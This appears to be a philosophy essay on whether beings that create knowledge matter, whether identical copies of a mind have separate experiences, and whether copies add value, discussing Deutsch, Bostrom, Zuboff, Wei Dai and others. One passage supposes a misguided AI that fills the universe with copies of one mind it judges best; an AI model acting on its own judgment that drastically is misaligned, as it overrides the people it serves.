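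Even if thinking is good in itself, the person who does it could still be replaceable. Suppose that Ana died painlessly in her sleep and that an equally gifted mathematician, who would not otherwise have existed, took her place. There would be as much good thinking as before. On Hurka's theory, everyone should promote the development of all people's abilities as far as possible, so the exchange isn't obviously a loss. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it treats people as containers for pleasure, and a theory that valued only thinking would treat them as containers for thought. A perfectionist can avoid this by separating what makes Ana's life go well from why her life counts. On this view, discovering things may make her life better, but her life counts because of what she is, even in years when she discovers nothing.

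### Infants, animals and people who explain nothing

If only the lives of beings that can create explanations count, the theory seems to leave out many beings that plainly matter.

Deutsch thinks young children learn their native language by guessing what people mean and correcting their guesses, which he tells Naval is "a massive intellectual task". On his view, children create knowledge in the same way as adults and have the same moral standing. But he accepts on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some people have brain damage so severe that they can't do even what an ape can. Future technology might repair the damage, but until then they can't create explanations, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it acceptable to hurt them.

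One could include these people, as a follower of Kant might include Mary, because they would have had the capacity if their brains had developed normally. This avoids the unwelcome conclusion, but it seems to do so for the wrong reason. Hurting a child with brain damage is wrong mainly because of what she feels, not because she might otherwise have been a physicist.

Animals are a greater problem for Deutsch because he thinks they don't create explanations. He cites research by Richard Byrne, who argued that apes can copy complicated behaviour by breaking it into parts, without understanding what each part is for. If that is right, dogs can't explain anything either, but kicking one is still wrong. A defender of the theory could make the much more plausible claim that creating knowledge is only one source of value, so dogs can matter for some other reason, such as their ability to suffer.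 But people can suffer too, so that reason presumably applies to them as well, and their ability to create knowledge may not be needed to explain why they matter.

### Sentience as a rival

The obvious rival basis for value is sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Sentience explains why infants, people with severe brain damage and dogs all matter. It also gives a better account of Ana's toothache, which is bad because of how it feels and would be just as bad if she had never proved anything.

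Sentience is less good at explaining why painlessly killing a person seems worse than painlessly killing a mouse. The person may lose more future pleasure, but that doesn't seem to be the whole difference. Ana would also lose her plans, the chance to finish her proof and the chance to change her mind about what to do with her life. Only a being that can form and revise goals can lose such things. So the capacity Deutsch describes may affect how much a being has to lose, even if it isn't what makes the being matter morally.

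In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel pleasure or pain. They can still have serious goals, such as advancing science. Chalmers thinks that killing one merely for convenience would be monstrous. If he is right, a being can matter without having any good or bad feelings. The example doesn't show that creating knowledge is enough to make a being matter, because Vulcans who advance science are also conscious.

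### Artificial creators of knowledge

Deutsch would count an artificial mind that created explanations as a person. He calls such a program an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in a talk presented in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he says that shackling its thinking would be slavery. He doesn't think anyone has built one. He tells Sana that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are very useful to him but are "nothing like" an AGI, and that progress with them leads in almost the opposite direction. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that in September 2025 he discussed a possible test with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that a future model would provide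 convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on which systems create knowledge, and it doesn't bear on whether creating knowledge makes them valuable. In October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has independently verified the collection as a whole, and OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents working on two unpublished research questions did all the engineering, but that the original authors rejected both results. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also doubts that current systems can form genuinely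 new concepts. His test is whether a model could rediscover relativity from the evidence available to Einstein. Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, which appeared in June, before OpenAI released the manuscripts, says that today's models probably couldn't.

### Discovery without consciousness

To judge whether creating knowledge is enough to make something valuable, we have to consider something that creates knowledge without being conscious. Evolution produced the fish's antifreeze genes without awareness, and nobody thinks we could wrong natural selection by interfering with it. Deutsch can dismiss this example because the genes contain no explanations.

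Suppose instead that an unconscious machine inside a distant asteroid invents explanations of everything it detects. It chooses its own problems and eventually proves Ana's theorem, but nobody will ever read its results. Then a rock hits the machine and it stops working. If nothing good has ended, creating knowledge isn't enough to make a thing valuable for its own sake. Moore would probably have said that little of value had ended, since nobody was enjoying anything. People who feel that something has been lost may be imagining a disappointed machine or, as with the libraries that outlast humanity, a future reader.

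Deutsch might deny that such a machine is possible. He tells Sana that creativity and consciousness seem to have evolved at the same time and that he would be very surprised if they were independent, though he adds that nobody can tell without a theory of how creativity works. Even if he is right that they always occur together, it doesn't follow that both confer value, just as it doesn't follow that kidneys pump blood because animals with hearts generally have them too.

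A defender could appeal to the machine's goals instead of its experiences. On a desire theory, something can be bad for a person who never finds out about it, such as a friend breaking a promise. If the machine wanted to finish a proof, perhaps the rock harmed it by preventing this. But that person is conscious and cares about the promise, while it is unclear whether a system that has never experienced anything can care about a proof or only behaves as if it does. Bradford's account leaves a similar doubt, because even if a machine performed a trillion calculations, it might be unclear whether it had made any effort.

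## Do two identical minds have two experiences or one?

Unlike the machine in the asteroid, the distant Ana in case (c) is conscious. When Ana sees the key step of her proof and feels delighted, her copy goes through exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks this delight is part of what makes the discovery good will want to know whether the universe contains it once or twice. That question has to be settled before asking whether a second experience adds value, because it can only add value if it exists.

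In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) calls the two answers Duplication and Unification. According to Duplication, two brains in the same conscious state have two distinct experiences that feel exactly alike. According to Unification, there is only one experience, and the second brain is a redundant basis for it. Bostrom assumes that experience depends on the physical state of the brain, so either brain alone would have produced this experience.

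He is counting experiences, not persons, and the two counts could differ. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, and two people might share a single experience. So even if the distant Ana is a different person from Ana, it doesn't follow that she has an experience of her own.

Bostrom argues that the disagreement is about more than words, even though everyone agrees that there are two brains in the same state. He says the answer affects what we ought to do and what we can learn from observation, and he bases his main arguments on these effects.

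### Pain that already exists elsewhere

Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If the copy will have a second pain, there is a strong reason not to make it. If it won't, someone who cares only about how much pain there is has no reason to object. Bostrom thinks the same issue arises for ordinary cruelty:

1. Torturing someone is no less wrong if a brain in exactly the same state as the victim's exists elsewhere.
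2. If Unification is true, torture in these circumstances adds no painful experience to the world.
3. Torture that adds no painful experience is less wrong than torture that does.
4. So Unification is false.

Premise 1 is hard to give up, but a defender of Unification can dispute premise 3. If two persons can share one experience, the victim and her distant copy are both in pain. The torturer has made the victim suffer when she would otherwise have been comfortable, and this wrongs her whether or not the pain is new to the universe. But Unification then matters much less for ethics, because we would count sufferers rather than experiences.

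Bostrom strengthens the argument by appealing to cosmology:

1. The universe is infinite, and chance processes throughout it have some probability of producing any given human brain state.
2. So every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever we do.
3. If Unification is true, there is only one experience of each exact kind, however many brains are in the corresponding state.
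4. So if Unification is true, nothing we do affects which human experiences exist.
5. But we do affect which experiences exist.
6. So Unification is false.

If Unification were true in such a universe, Ana would not add any pain to it by hitting her brother's thumb with a hammer, or any pleasure by telling him a joke.

Infinite size isn't enough for premise 2, because an infinite row of zeros never contains a seven. Chance must also produce enough variety, which Bostrom thinks our best physical theories imply. It would be strange if the harm in hitting someone's thumb depended on whether astronomers find that the universe is finite, so a defender of Unification does better to reject premise 5 and say that we affect who has each experience, not which experiences there are. Duplication also has a difficulty, since adding one pain to infinitely many doesn't increase their number, and a parallel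 argument about value in an infinite universe faces the same problem. But Duplication at least implies that hitting the thumb causes a pain that would not otherwise have existed.

His argument about observation starts from the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is about 2.7 kelvin. In a universe that contains every possible observation, a few observers with faulty instruments read 3.1. Our reading is still good evidence, because if the temperature is 2.7, observers have far more experiences of reading 2.7 than 3.1. If Unification is true, however, there is only one experience of each exact kind, and presumably there are as many kinds of experience of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7. The two readings would then be equally common among experiences whatever the temperature was, so our reading would not be evidence of it. A defender of Unification could count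 brains instead, but would have to explain why extra brains affect the evidence when they add no experiences.

### One experience in two places

Most people probably find Duplication more natural even without these arguments. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* describes a "very strong intuition" that duplicating a mind, its history and its surroundings far away would exactly double the number of conscious minds. Bostrom adds that Unification seems to make your experience depend on events in other galaxies. On that view, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it returns to states that already exist elsewhere.

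Zuboff's *One Self* (1990) defends a form of Unification that avoids this result. He compares an experience to a novel. If a bookshop has two copies of *Huckleberry Finn*, it has two books but only one novel and one Huck. Both books contain the story, and it doesn't vanish from one when the shop acquires the other. Similarly, two brains could both realize the same experience without either becoming unconscious.

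Zuboff's argument for this view begins with two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A scientist gives both the same stimulation, so that everything seems the same to each, and then instantly exchanges a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other. If one of the brains is yours, it seems that you stay where you are, and the same seems true after the second, third and fourth exchanges. But all the matter has now changed places, just as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and swapped them, in which case you would have moved. Zuboff thinks the difference between swapping the brains in quarters and swapping them whole is too slight to determine where you are. He concludes that there was only ever one experience and one subject, present at both ends of the table.

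Bostrom replies that Duplication can easily describe this case. There are two streams of experience throughout, one at each end of the table. Whether the brains have changed places or only exchanged their matter is a question about the identity of brains or people, and there are two experiences either way. His reply seems right. Zuboff's example counts against the idea that each subject is tied to a particular piece of matter, but it doesn't show that there is only one experience.

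Zuboff also argues from probability. On the usual view, you could exist only if particular atoms came together to form you, which was overwhelmingly unlikely. Your existence would have needed far less luck if it didn't matter which atoms formed you, so he infers that it doesn't. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about persons, and one person who exists wherever the pattern occurs could still have a separate experience in each place.

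The comparison with novels shows that Unification is coherent. It also suggests that "How many experiences are there?" may be as ambiguous as "How many books are there?", with one answer for types and another for tokens. A defender of Unification must then explain why we should count types when we ask how much pain there is. A dentist with two identical patients in identical pain would normally count two toothaches.

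### Splitting a computer in two

If Duplication is true, there must be some point in the copying of a mind at which the second experience begins. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Imagine one that runs a simulation of Ana's mind, together with a simulated office for her to work in. Two such computers with the same program and the same starting state would stay in step indefinitely, as long as chance played no part. Bostrom turns one computer into two, beginning with a single copper wire:

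1. Current flows along the wire.
2. We imagine a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation where we imagined the plane.
4. We pull the two halves apart and adjust the power so that each computer runs at the original current and voltage.

Once we have done the same to every other component, there are two computers. Imagining a plane has no effect on a wire, and step 4 only moves things that already work separately, so the second experience must begin at step 3. But no current was crossing the plane, so the insulation changes only what would have happened in other circumstances, not what actually happens in the wire. Before step 3, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half. After step 3, it couldn't, and if the two halves of the computer received different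 inputs, each would process its own.

Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends on something like this independence. Someone who thinks experience depends only on what actually happens in a system has to reject this and say either that there were two experiences from the start or that there is still only one at the end.

Step 3 can happen gradually. If we double and insulate only one logic gate, and its two outputs then flow back together, there is no second experience, because a single gate's operation is far too simple to produce one. If we double longer stretches of the circuit and keep them separate for longer, we eventually reach one that could have produced some experience on its own. Under Bostrom's rule, only that part of the experience then exists twice. For example, if the doubled stretch were enough to produce Ana's experience of a ringing telephone, there might be two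 experiences of the ringing but only one of the page in front of her.

Alternatively, we could insulate the whole computer at once, but so thinly that signals leak through. Bostrom models this with a probability *P* that a signal gets across at any moment. There is one computer when *P* is 1 and two when *P* is 0. If the places that leak are fixed at random at the start, some stretches of the circuit are doubled and others aren't, as before. If they keep changing at random, there will usually be so many connections that the halves can't work independently. On a very rare run, though, every leak might stay closed throughout. Whether there are then two experiences depends on whether a system has to be reliable to run a program, or only has to go through the right states.

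### Less than one experience

A single unreliable computer raises the same problem, so we can't avoid it by rejecting Duplication. An AND gate should output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose a gate has a reliable core, but a chance device sometimes switches the core off and produces a random output. If the device never interferes during a run, Bostrom thinks we may say that the computer ran the program. If the device interferes but its random outputs happen to be correct, the computer has only mimicked the program.

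Now suppose there is no separate device, and each gate has a 0.99 chance of giving the correct output. A sequence of a thousand steps will go entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. On that run, does the computer have the experience that a reliable one would have had? We can imagine a series of computers, each slightly less reliable than the last, ending with one whose parts are no better than coin tosses. Even if the last one happens to go through all the right states, it isn't running a program. No part of the experience drops out before the rest, because every component is equally unreliable. Bostrom finds it implausible that the whole experience disappears when the chance of a correct output falls by some tiny amount.

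He suggests instead that the quantity of experience falls gradually. A fairly unreliable computer might have 0.85 of an experience, which would feel just like a whole one. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, the pain hurts as much as before, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have headaches that are exactly alike.

This also gives Bostrom a reply to Chalmers, who imagines replacing someone's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. If the person's experience faded along the way, bright red might become a dull pink without the person noticing, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Bostrom points out that if only the quantity of experience fell, there would be no change in quality to notice.

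However, the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't prove that there are fractions of an experience. There is no precise number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but we say it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald, not that he is 0.85 of a bald man. Bostrom accepts that one could describe the unreliable computer this way too. He proposes fractions as a refinement of our ordinary concept of a mind, which makes them more like a useful convention than a discovery.

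In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) distinguish between the number of subjects being a definite fraction and there being no definite number. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as the warmth of tea and the taste of a cake. They think that if we connected two conscious brains one nerve fibre at a time until there was a single subject, it would be surprising if one particular fibre turned two subjects into one. They argue only that the number isn't always both definite and whole, and they admit that it isn't obvious what would make it 0.8 rather than some other fraction.

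They answer the objection that nobody can imagine being 0.8 of a subject by saying that the demand to imagine it contradicts itself, because it asks for the one definite way it feels to be something that has no one definite way it feels. This answers the objection well, but it gives us no reason to believe in any particular fraction.

### Thicker wires

The same procedure in reverse raises a puzzle about hardware. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, a forum post, imagines a computer printed on a flat sheet. If we stick two of them together face to face, one a mirror image of the other, we get one computer that is twice as thick. If we peel them apart, we have two again. There are at least three ways to count the experiences when these computers simulate Ana:

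| Arrangement | Count physical systems | Weight by hardware | Count distinct computations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One thin computer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two thin computers joined into a thick one | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate thin computers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One computer ten times as thick | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Counting physical systems fits Duplication, but it means that peeling the sheets apart creates a second experience. If the simulated Ana has a toothache, a technician could double the pain by separating the sheets, even though neither half would do anything new. Bostrom can soften this a little by letting the quantity of experience rise gradually from 1 to 2 as the halves become more independent.

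It is also unclear what counts as one system, for example when two computers run separately but compare their results every second and shut down if they disagree. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, discusses a real case: the clusters of processors that run chatbots often interweave the computations for many conversations. If each computation would have produced consciousness on its own, there might be many minds in one cluster or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and doesn't see how to choose between them. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* raises a similar problem for collections of people. If the whole of China formed a mind, we would have to ask whether China minus one unimportant citizen was another mind with its own moral weight.

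Weighting by hardware avoids any jump when the technician separates the sheets, since the amount of material stays the same. But it implies that a simulated person on a computer with wires ten times as thick has ten times as much pain, even though she feels, thinks and says the same things. A wasteful computer would produce more happiness than an efficient one running the same happy life. We would also have to decide whether to measure the volume of the wires, the number of atoms or the current, and it is hard to see what could make one of these the right choice.

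*Double-thick transistors* uses a bet to argue against weighting minds by the amount of hardware that runs them. Suppose there is an equal chance of one thin computer or two separate ones, and the simulated person in each can buy a ticket for a price *p* that pays 1 if there are two computers. The total loss is *p* if there is one computer, and the total gain is 2(1 − *p*) if there are two. The bet breaks even when *p* = 2(1 − *p*), or *p* = 2/3. If a single double-thick computer replaces the two separate ones, the person in it buys only one ticket, so the bet breaks even when *p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1/2. Since the thick computer adds only one bettor, the paper concludes that it has no more experience than a thin one.

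This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price depends on how many tickets the experimenter sells. A single person who had to buy two tickets whenever the ticket would win would also pay up to 2/3, and nobody would infer that she had two experiences. The post's better point is that someone taking dinner orders would get the same order from the thick computer as from a thin one, although we might expect an order for two meals if the thick computer contained two people.

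If we count distinct computations, thickness is irrelevant and the technician can't double anyone's pain. But this is Unification applied to computers, so it has the same problems with torture and infinite universes. It also makes the count sensitive to tiny differences. If one of two otherwise identical simulations shows Ana a slightly paler sky, there are two computations instead of one, and the amount of pain would double unless we ignored differences unrelated to the pain.

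The thick wires are mainly a problem for copies that share hardware or are close enough to join together. The distant Ana has her own brain, about as large as Ana's and completely independent of it. Case (c) therefore has two experiences if we count systems or weight them by hardware, and one only if we count distinct computations. Someone can accept Duplication for the two Anas without knowing how many experiences a computer with leaky insulation has.

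### Two experiences, but how much value?

Unification would largely settle what an exact copy is worth to someone who values only experiences. If Ana and her distant copy share a single delight, there is no second delight to add. Duplication settles much less, because all four ways of counting value, from the linear view to the loss view, are compatible with there being two delights. Similarly, people can agree that two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are two books and still disagree about whether printing the second one made the world better.

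Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that two independent runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. This is a claim about the amount of experience. It implies that two runs are twice as good only if value is proportional to amount, which people who hold the diminishing view reject. Similarly, a commenter in the forum discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* accepts Bostrom's argument that two identical simulations would have separate experiences, but thinks that whether to prefer two depends on whether one values having the second. Wei Dai's thought experiment in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* concerns this question of value.

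Bostrom's argument about torture doesn't settle whether copies add value. It relies on the conviction that a second pain is just as bad as the first, and someone who doubts that repeated experiences add value will doubt this too, or accept it only for pain. One can consistently think that two identical agonies are twice as bad as one but that two identical discoveries are not twice as good. Bostrom also suggests that the ethical implications may be part of what it means to say there are two experiences. If so, Duplication already includes a view about whether copies matter, and we can't first establish it on neutral grounds and then use it to show that they do.

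Someone who values only distinct knowledge doesn't need to know whether Ana and the distant Ana have two experiences or share one. The distant Ana knows nothing that Ana doesn't, so the number of distinct known truths is the same either way. Even someone who counts each person's knowledge separately may not need to choose between Duplication and Unification. Ana still knows her theorem during dreamless sleep, when she has no experience, so two people could each know it without having two experiences.

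## Why might an exact copy add little or no value?

Even if Ana and the distant Ana each feel a separate delight when they see the key step of the proof, someone may think the universe is hardly better for containing both delights. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and decision theory, illustrates this view with an imagined choice in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*.

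### One copy for certain, or a gamble on a hundred

A powerful being tells you that you and all other humans live in a computer simulation. A hundred identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. They can't communicate, but they started with the same program and data, so the people in them always think and do the same things. The organization that runs the computers is almost out of money, and you may choose what it does:

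- A: It shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one running until the universe ends.
- B: It stakes its remaining money on a bet that it has a 1 in 100 chance of winning. If it wins, it can keep all 100 copies running. If it loses, it must shut them all down.

The expected number of surviving copies is 1 in both cases, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. Someone who holds the linear view should therefore be indifferent. Dai prefers A, and so do most of the readers who replied to him. He calls the intuition behind this preference "identical copy immortality", the idea that losing copies takes away little of value as long as one lives on.

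If one copy alone is worth 10, the different ways of counting give these results:

| View | Value of A | Expected value of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 10 | 10 |
| Diminishing: each copy after the first adds 5 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Diminishing: each copy adds half as much as the one before | 10 | about 0.2 |
| Equal-value | 10 | 0.1 |

A is better on every view except the linear one, so preferring A shows at most that later copies add less than the first, not that they add little. We can find out how much less by improving the odds in B. If each copy after the first adds 5, a 2% chance of saving all hundred is slightly better than A. Someone who would turn down a 50% chance of saving them all must think the hundred copies are worth less than 20, which means the other 99 together add less than the first.

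One reader explained the preference for A as risk aversion, since many people would rather have something for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred times as much. Another replied that people are cautious with money because their first hundred dollars are worth more to them than their last hundred. If people are cautious about copies for the same reason, they are already assuming that later copies matter less, which is what we wanted to find out. This reply is correct on the standard theory of rational choice, where being averse to risk means that each further amount of a good matters less. Some philosophers reject that theory, including Lara Buchak, who argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when every unit of a good is worth the same. On her view, someone could value all hundred copies equally and still choose A.

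A preference for A, which keeps one simulation for certain, could reflect risk aversion rather than a discount for copies. Suppose the hundred simulations contained a hundred different civilizations, all equally good. Many people would still choose A over B's 99% chance of losing them all, because B would probably end all history. So a preference for A is evidence about the value of copies only if it is stronger when the simulations are identical than when they are different.

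The value of a backup may also influence the choice, as it does with photocopies of a proof, because somebody may later find the money to copy a surviving simulation. Another reader therefore suggested assuming that the organization archives the program and data whatever happens. It is simpler to assume that nobody will ever restart anything. Anyone who cares much less about choosing A under that assumption was mainly thinking of the surviving copy as a backup.

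Another objection was that people choose A out of self-interest, while an impartial utilitarian would be indifferent. But your own simulation has a 1% chance of surviving under either option, so A is no safer for you unless you count the survival of any copy as your own. A only raises the chance that somebody just like you survives, from 1% to 100%. Some readers argued that you should take this improvement even if you doubt that it matters, because you lose nothing by it. That is a sensible way to break a tie, but it makes the preference for A even weaker evidence, because someone who only wanted to break a tie would switch to B as soon as the chance of winning rose to 2%.

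One reader, however, thought B was obviously right, because A dooms 99 beings for certain while B leaves some hope of saving everyone. He also found it nobler for all the copies to face the gamble together than for each to hope that it would be the survivor. He treats every copy as someone whose death matters in full, and he also seems to value solidarity, which has nothing to do with how many copies there are.

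### Fifty copies that are already safe

In a variation suggested by another reader, somebody richer is running fifty more copies of the same simulation that are certain to continue. The choice between A and B now seems much less important. On the linear view, they are equally good, as before, because A leaves 51 copies and B leaves 51 on average. They are also equally good on the equal-value view, because the fifty safe copies already provide all the possible value. Preferring A in Dai's original case but being indifferent here therefore fits the equal-value view better than the linear view, which implies indifference in both cases.

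The reader drew the opposite lesson, arguing that in a large enough universe, other copies of us will continue to exist no matter what the organization does, so we should be indifferent in Dai's original case too. To check that this wasn't absurd, he added an option C, in which the organization turns off every computer and spends the money on having a good time. He still thought C was worse than A or B, even though on the equal-value view it would do no harm if other copies were safe elsewhere. His ranking suggests that he thought the hundred copies added some value to those that already existed.

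Dai saw a related difficulty for his own intuition. On some interpretations of quantum theory, the universe keeps branching, and people very like us live on in other branches after we die in this one. If it is enough for one copy to survive somewhere, we shouldn't much mind dying here. Dai accepted that we do mind, and said he had no theory of why the intuition applies to simulations but not to branches. He suggested in the discussion that it may hold only for copies that are fairly close together. But it is hard to see why distance should affect value. If it does, the intuition may not apply to the distant Ana.

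### A universe full of one mind

Dai also imagines a misguided artificial intelligence that decides some particular mind is the best possible one, perhaps because it feels intense pleasure, and fills the universe with identical copies of it. Most people think this would be a terrible waste, but on the linear view it could be the best possible use of the universe.

Two things besides the copying might explain why the example is so unattractive. First, a mind that only feels pleasure has no friends and learns nothing, so a universe filled with slightly different minds of this sort might seem just as bleak. Second, the copies take up space that other people could have occupied. We might call that a waste without thinking that an additional copy is worthless.

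Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper in population ethics, removes the first of these problems. It compares two worlds with the same enormous number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Forethought thinks that Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply that it is worse:

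1. Take Variety and raise everyone's well-being to the level of the best-off person, so that nobody loses and almost everybody gains. The new world is better than Variety.
2. The new world and Homogeneity have the same number of people at each level of well-being. If only these numbers matter, the two worlds are equally good.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

Forethought avoids this conclusion by denying that only the numbers at each level matter. It considers the objection that we like variety only because it helps people learn and explore, or because we are unsure what is valuable and don't want to bet everything on one kind of life. It grants that these are good reasons for variety, but still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for them. It imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything humans have known, which never happens because the universe instead repeats,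 almost endlessly, another moment that is very slightly better. Forethought sees this as a tremendous loss.

Someone can share this feeling without thinking that copies add little. Suppose that lives in Variety are worth between 9 and 10, with an average of 9.5, and that lives in Homogeneity are all worth 10. If each copy counted for just over 5% less than a unique life, Variety would already be better. The comparison is also between copies and different lives that could exist instead. In case (c), the distant Ana didn't take another mathematician's place, so the question is whether adding her is better than adding no one.

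A reader of Dai's post tried to measure the discount with a smaller example, in which eight people must die from a group of nine identical Bobs and one Alice. He thought we should spare Alice and one Bob instead of choosing at random. A lottery would give each person a one-in-five chance of living, while his rule gives Alice certainty and each Bob one chance in nine. If the Bobs are separate people, they could complain that this is unfair. And because two people survive either way, the rule shows only that he would rather have a Bob and an Alice than two Bobs. A harder choice would be between losing Alice and losing two of the nine Bobs. Anyone who would give up two Bobs to save her must value surplus Bobs less than half as much as her, or have some other reason to favour her.

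Another reader imagined an artificial mind that pays 10 units of value to see a film worth 100. For 1,000 units, the cinema offers to make ten thousand copies of the mind, show them all the film, and then merge them into one mind that remembers it once. The linear view puts the benefit at a million units, yet the reader thought any sane mind would decline. That may be true, but customers usually consider what they themselves will get for their money. The mind will leave with the same memory either way, so it may decline even if ten thousand enjoyable evenings would make the world much better.

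### Would you dig a trench for a copy?

In June 2010, a contributor to LessWrong, the forum where Dai's post had appeared, asked readers how much work they would do to create another copy of themselves. The copy would live in a separate world exactly like theirs, and nothing could pass between the two. The contributor asked whether they would spend a day, a month or a year digging a trench with a pickaxe under a harsh taskmaster, and whether ten copies would be ten times as good as one. Readers chose whether to answer, and some were thinking of copies they could meet, so the replies are weak evidence of what people in general believe, but the reasons readers gave are more useful.

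Some said that an undiverged copy is worth nothing because it is the same person, with the same thoughts and feelings. This is close to the view that two identical minds share one experience, and it has the same difficulties. Others wanted the person with their present memories and plans to go on to new and pleasant experiences, and said that a copy in another world wouldn't help with that. That is a good reason for an egoist not to dig, but it doesn't show that the copy's own pleasant experiences have no value, since a stranger's have value even though you will never feel them.

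One reader thought that worlds that can't affect us should play no part in our decisions. But the decision to create such a world does affect it. If the copy would spend its life in agony, its suffering would matter even if we were cut off from it afterwards. Another reader complained that the options didn't allow for a copy with negative value, which someone might work to prevent.

The reason most relevant to knowledge came from a reader who imagined being a great composer and asked what good it would do for his copy to write the same outstanding symphony. He thought that goodness lies in creating beautiful or profound things, and that a universe with two copies of something contains hardly any more beauty or profundity than a universe with one. A related suggestion compared copies of a person to duplicate files, which a computer can store in almost no extra space. The composer's case is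 persuasive if the value lies in the symphony. If some of it lies in composing or hearing music, the copy may add value, because a second composer is absorbed in the work and a second audience hears music it would otherwise have missed.

One reader argued against a discount, pointing out that physicists who treat the world as branching give more weight to an outcome the more of reality it occupies. If copies resemble branches, ten should count ten times as much as one. Another reader thought the first copy would be worth some work because nothing like it existed yet, but later copies would lack this novelty.

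Willingness to dig is also an odd measure of value. Few people would spend a year digging so that a new person could live happily in a world the diggers would never visit. They may think this person's life would be very good and still not feel obliged to bring it about. To learn what people think about copying, we would have to ask how much less they would do for a copy than for someone new.

### Variety as a good

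The intuitions about Dai's simulations and the filled universe would be more convincing if a general principle explained them. The obvious candidate is that variety adds value. Lemos (2010), in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value*, argues that the importance of variety is a serious problem for theories on which the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Roderick Chisholm, developing an idea of Franz Brentano's, had already proposed the principle that, other things being equal, it is better to combine two unlike goods than two that are alike. Suppose an hour looking at a painting and an hour listening to a quartet are each worth 10. If an hour of each is better than two identical hours with the painting, the two totals cannot both be 20.

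The principle doesn't settle whether repetition reduces value or variety adds a bonus. Two identical hours might be worth 15 and the mixed pair 20, or the identical hours might be worth the full 20 and the mixed pair 25. If variety is only a bonus, the distant Ana adds no bonus but still adds as much as Ana would have added alone. People who argue from the value of variety to the low value of copies therefore need the further claim that repetition reduces value.

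They also assume that how much value a thing adds depends partly on its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* gives the common example of pleasure in someone else's pain, which many people think is not good even though pleasure usually is.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2011) defends a broader view in *Value Holism*. He argues that what a moment adds to a life depends on the rest of that life, and that what a life adds to the world depends on which other lives there are. His main example within a life has the same form as Dai's choice. A 25-year-old woman can either live to 75 for certain or accept an even chance of living to 125 or dying immediately. She can expect fifty more years in both cases. Chappell thinks she should take the certain fifty years, and not just because she dislikes risk. A hundred more years aren't twice as good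 as fifty, since she can probably do most of what she wants in life in the first fifty.

He doesn't think additional time always counts for less. For someone who would otherwise die in a year, twenty more years could be worth over twenty times as much as one more year, because they might allow her to raise a family. The value of the extra years depends on what they make possible, given what she has already done.

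This explanation doesn't apply to separate minds. A second fifty years adds less to one life because the same person has already raised her children and finished her best work. The distant Ana has done neither. Her fifty years are her only chance to have a family and prove the theorem. Ana's achievements don't make these things any less important in the distant Ana's life.

Chappell also considers a patient who is half-conscious during a long and painful operation, and whose moments of pain eventually become indistinguishable to her. He suggests that how long an experience lasts for someone depends on how much her mind represents, and that a repeated moment may add nothing if the mind merely registers "the same again". On this suggestion, four hours of such pain might be no worse than two. But this case too concerns a single mind. The distant Ana's mind represents every part of her afternoon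 in full, just as Ana's does, and doesn't represent it as a repetition of Ana's.

Chappell proposes that diversity across a population is valuable in itself, partly as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Forethought tries to extend the preference for variety within one life to whole populations. Most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. Some utilitarians say that to judge a world impartially, we should imagine living through every life in it, one after another. If we would want variety in that enormous life, we should want it in the world. Forethought thinks this argument should carry at least some weight, even for people who don't accept that the same trade-offs apply within and between lives.

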